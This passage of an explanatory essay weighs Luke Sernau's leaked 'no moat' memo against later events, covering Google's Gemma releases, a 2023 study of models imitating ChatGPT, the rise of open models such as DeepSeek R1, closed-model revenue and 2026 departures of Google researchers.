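Google's actions matched Sernau's advice on small models but not on large ones. It announced Gemini, its main family of models, in May 2023, launched it that December and has kept the main models closed. People can use them in Google's products or pay for access but cannot download the weights. On the July 2023 call, Google's finance chief, Ruth Porat, told investors to expect investment in data centres and chips to rise through 2024, mainly because of AI.

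In February 2024 Google released Gemma, a family of small models with downloadable weights. The first two had 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, well under Sernau's upper limit of 20 billion for a small model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* describes the family as "lightweight, open models" built from the same technology as Gemini. This is close to what he had proposed. Google kept its largest models closed, which is consistent with that proposal but goes against his view that giant models were slowing the company down.

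Gemma has since grown into a large project. The newest generation is Gemma 4. Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models* (2026) links to a version with 31 billion parameters, above Sernau's limit. In June, Lacombe and Martins (2026), in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, presented a model designed to run on a laptop. Two months later, Farabet and Lacombe (2026), in *Inside the Gemmaverse*, announced that Gemma had passed one billion downloads. This doesn't measure the number of users, since one developer or automated system can download the same model many times. In early December, Razzaq (2026), in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*, reported on a Gemma 4 model that predicts how cells react to drugs. Google had adapted an existing model to a new use, as Sernau had urged it to do where possible.

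### Whether the document led to Gemma

Gemma came out nine months after the leak and fits the advice well, but this does not show that Sernau caused it. Google had published the weights of language models before he wrote, including Flan-T5 in 2022. After the leak, in July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use, and developers who built on Meta's models were not building on Google's. A manager at Google could have seen this as a reason to release Gemma even if they had never read Sernau's document.

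The little evidence about the people in charge points slightly the other way. Hassabis ran the division that developed Gemma, and seven months before its release he said he had not read the document in detail. Other people may have made the case to him, and some of them may have got it from Sernau. Settling the question would require a planning record from inside Google or a statement from someone who took part in the decision, and neither seems to be public.

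### How close open models were in 2023

Sernau wrote that the best open models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". He relied mainly on three comparisons:

- **Vicuna.** OpenAI's GPT-4 graded the answers, and Vicuna's makers reported about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Bard. Sernau himself distrusted this method.
- **Koala.** People compared its answers with ChatGPT's. In more than half of the cases they preferred Koala's or had no preference.
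- **Open Assistant.** People preferred its answers 48.3% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.7%.

The Koala result is weaker than it sounds, because it counts every tie in Koala's favour. Suppose people prefer Koala in 30 out of 100 comparisons, prefer ChatGPT in 45, and see no difference in 25. Koala is then "preferred or tied" in 55 cases and ChatGPT in 70. Sernau mentioned that ChatGPT kept a slight edge, but he headed the entry with the claim that real humans could not tell the two apart, which does not follow from the figure.

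A more basic weakness of all three comparisons is that they measure which answer a judge likes, and a judge may like a wrong answer. Later in May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested how much this matters. They cited SemiAnalysis' post as an example of the belief that leading AI companies would soon have no competitive advantage. The team included all seven of Koala's authors, so it was hardly hostile to open models.

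The team fine-tuned models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, most of them from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. That result would have fitted easily into Sernau's timeline.

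Next, the researchers gave the models tests with correct answers, covering factual knowledge, academic subjects and programming. General imitation of ChatGPT did not improve the models on any of these tests, and sometimes made them worse. The scores on Natural Questions, which tests factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, were as follows.

| Model | Before imitation | After general imitation | After imitation on similar questions |
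|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | | |

The models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation did 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, did 83% of the time. In one example, the imitation explained a machine learning technique as confidently and neatly as ChatGPT but got it completely wrong. Raters without special knowledge could easily miss such errors. GPT-4 showed the same pattern as a grader, which is a further reason to doubt the Vicuna result.

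The last column of the table supports Sernau on a narrower point. For that test, the researchers generated about 6,000 examples that resembled the questions, and training on them closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT. A company that needs a model for one well-defined task may therefore do well with a small open one.

Gudibande and colleagues also acknowledged that ChatGPT might have seen some of the test questions in training, and that their study had tried only simple ways of imitating it. They did not test Open Assistant's method, which used human ratings. Still, the results are good evidence against the claim that the best small models had nearly caught up in ability. Sernau was right that people often liked the small models' answers about as much as ChatGPT's.

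The researchers also found that a larger base model (the model before fine-tuning) helped much more than further imitation did. They concluded that companies could protect their advantage, or moat, by training powerful base models, which takes a great deal of data and computing power. But they added that groups with equally good base models can easily copy each other's style and behaviour. The moat therefore depends on nobody giving away a comparable base model.

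### Open models in 2025 and 2026

Several companies have since given away very good open models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1, then OpenAI's best generally available reasoning model, on tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had launched the full version of o1 only the month before. This was much stronger evidence than Sernau had in 2023, because the tests had correct answers.

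OpenAI responded to the competition by releasing its first open models since 2019, after Meta and then a wave of Chinese companies had published some of the best available, according to Evans's 2025 newsletter *10 August*. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in the same week but kept it closed, much as Google keeps Gemini closed and Gemma open. Sernau had predicted that open models would eventually eclipse OpenAI "unless they change their stance", and OpenAI had now partly changed it.

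The gap continued to shrink at times. In July 2026, *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) described what appeared to be another major step towards closing it. But the best open models are still some months behind the best closed ones. Sernau was right that a lead in model quality would not last long, but open models have so far not overtaken the leaders as he predicted, because the leaders keep releasing better models too. He set no date, so the prediction could still come true.

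He was further off about who would do the work. He credited universities and companies too, but his argument rested on many people cheaply improving small models, each with "an evening, and a beefy laptop". The strongest open models now come from well-funded Chinese laboratories. The hedge fund High-Flyer finances DeepSeek, and the technology group Alibaba is among the backers of Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, more than the 540 billion that Sernau cited as an example of Google's unwieldy approach, although it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token.

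Meta, which Sernau called the one clear winner, did not keep its position either. By August 2025 Evans considered its Llama models too far behind for people who wanted to run and customise a model themselves. The open models that caught up with the leaders started from new base models, which their makers had trained from scratch at great expense, whereas Sernau had expected cheap improvements to Meta's models to win out.

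Cheap fine-tuning turned out to be more powerful than the results of 2023 suggested. DeepSeek trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, and the models became much better at mathematics. Copying a stronger model can evidently pass on more than style if there are enough examples and they show the reasoning, but the stronger model has to be built first.

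### Whether people pay for closed models

Sernau also predicted that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was comparable. OpenAI's revenue is the most obvious evidence against this. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualised revenue at about $2 billion for 2023 and more than $20 billion for 2025. Much of that growth came in the year after DeepSeek released R1 for free.

This does not quite refute him. His prediction depended on the free model being comparable, and a customer who wants the best model still has to pay for a closed one. Using an open model isn't free, since somebody has to provide the computers and keep it running. Many customers probably pay as much to have that done for them as for the quality of the answers. A moat is also supposed to protect profits, and OpenAI was still losing money in 2025. Its revenue shows that people will pay for closed models,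 but not that OpenAI can keep its prices high enough to make a profit.

Google's results are harder to interpret, because most users of its AI pay nothing. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, reported that revenue from Search and related advertising had grown by 19% in a year. He credited Google's AI investments and its "full-stack approach", meaning that it makes everything from the chips to the products. Three years earlier, on the call from which the press took "positioned us well", the growth rate had been 2%. A chief executive has an incentive to credit his own strategy, and advertising can grow for other reasons. Even so, free models do not appear to have taken away Google's business. In his interview with Nilay Patel, Pichai said that six of Google's products had more than 2 billion users each. Sernau did not discuss this advantage, which nobody can gain by downloading a model.

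### Bill Gurley's call in 2026

Sernau's point that secrecy is of little use while researchers keep leaving has held up better. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to found a company with three colleagues, and Hassabis gave up daily management of Google DeepMind, which SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) described as moving "upstairs". Two other leading researchers had reportedly gone to OpenAI and Anthropic not long before (Bao, *Google’s “Employee No. 30” Jeff Dean Leaves With Three Scientists*, 2026).

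One commentator on X declared "Game over" for Google. The investor Bill Gurley disagreed, but said that Google had only one option left: to embrace open models fully, as it had done with Android and with Kubernetes, its open-source software for running programs across many computers. He said this two weeks before Google announced Gemma's billionth download, so he evidently did not think Gemma was enough. He was also asking for more than Sernau, who wanted Google to publish only small models. However, Android earns Google money through search advertising and the app store, and in the post that Bao quotes, Gurley did not explain how Google would earn money from models it gave away.
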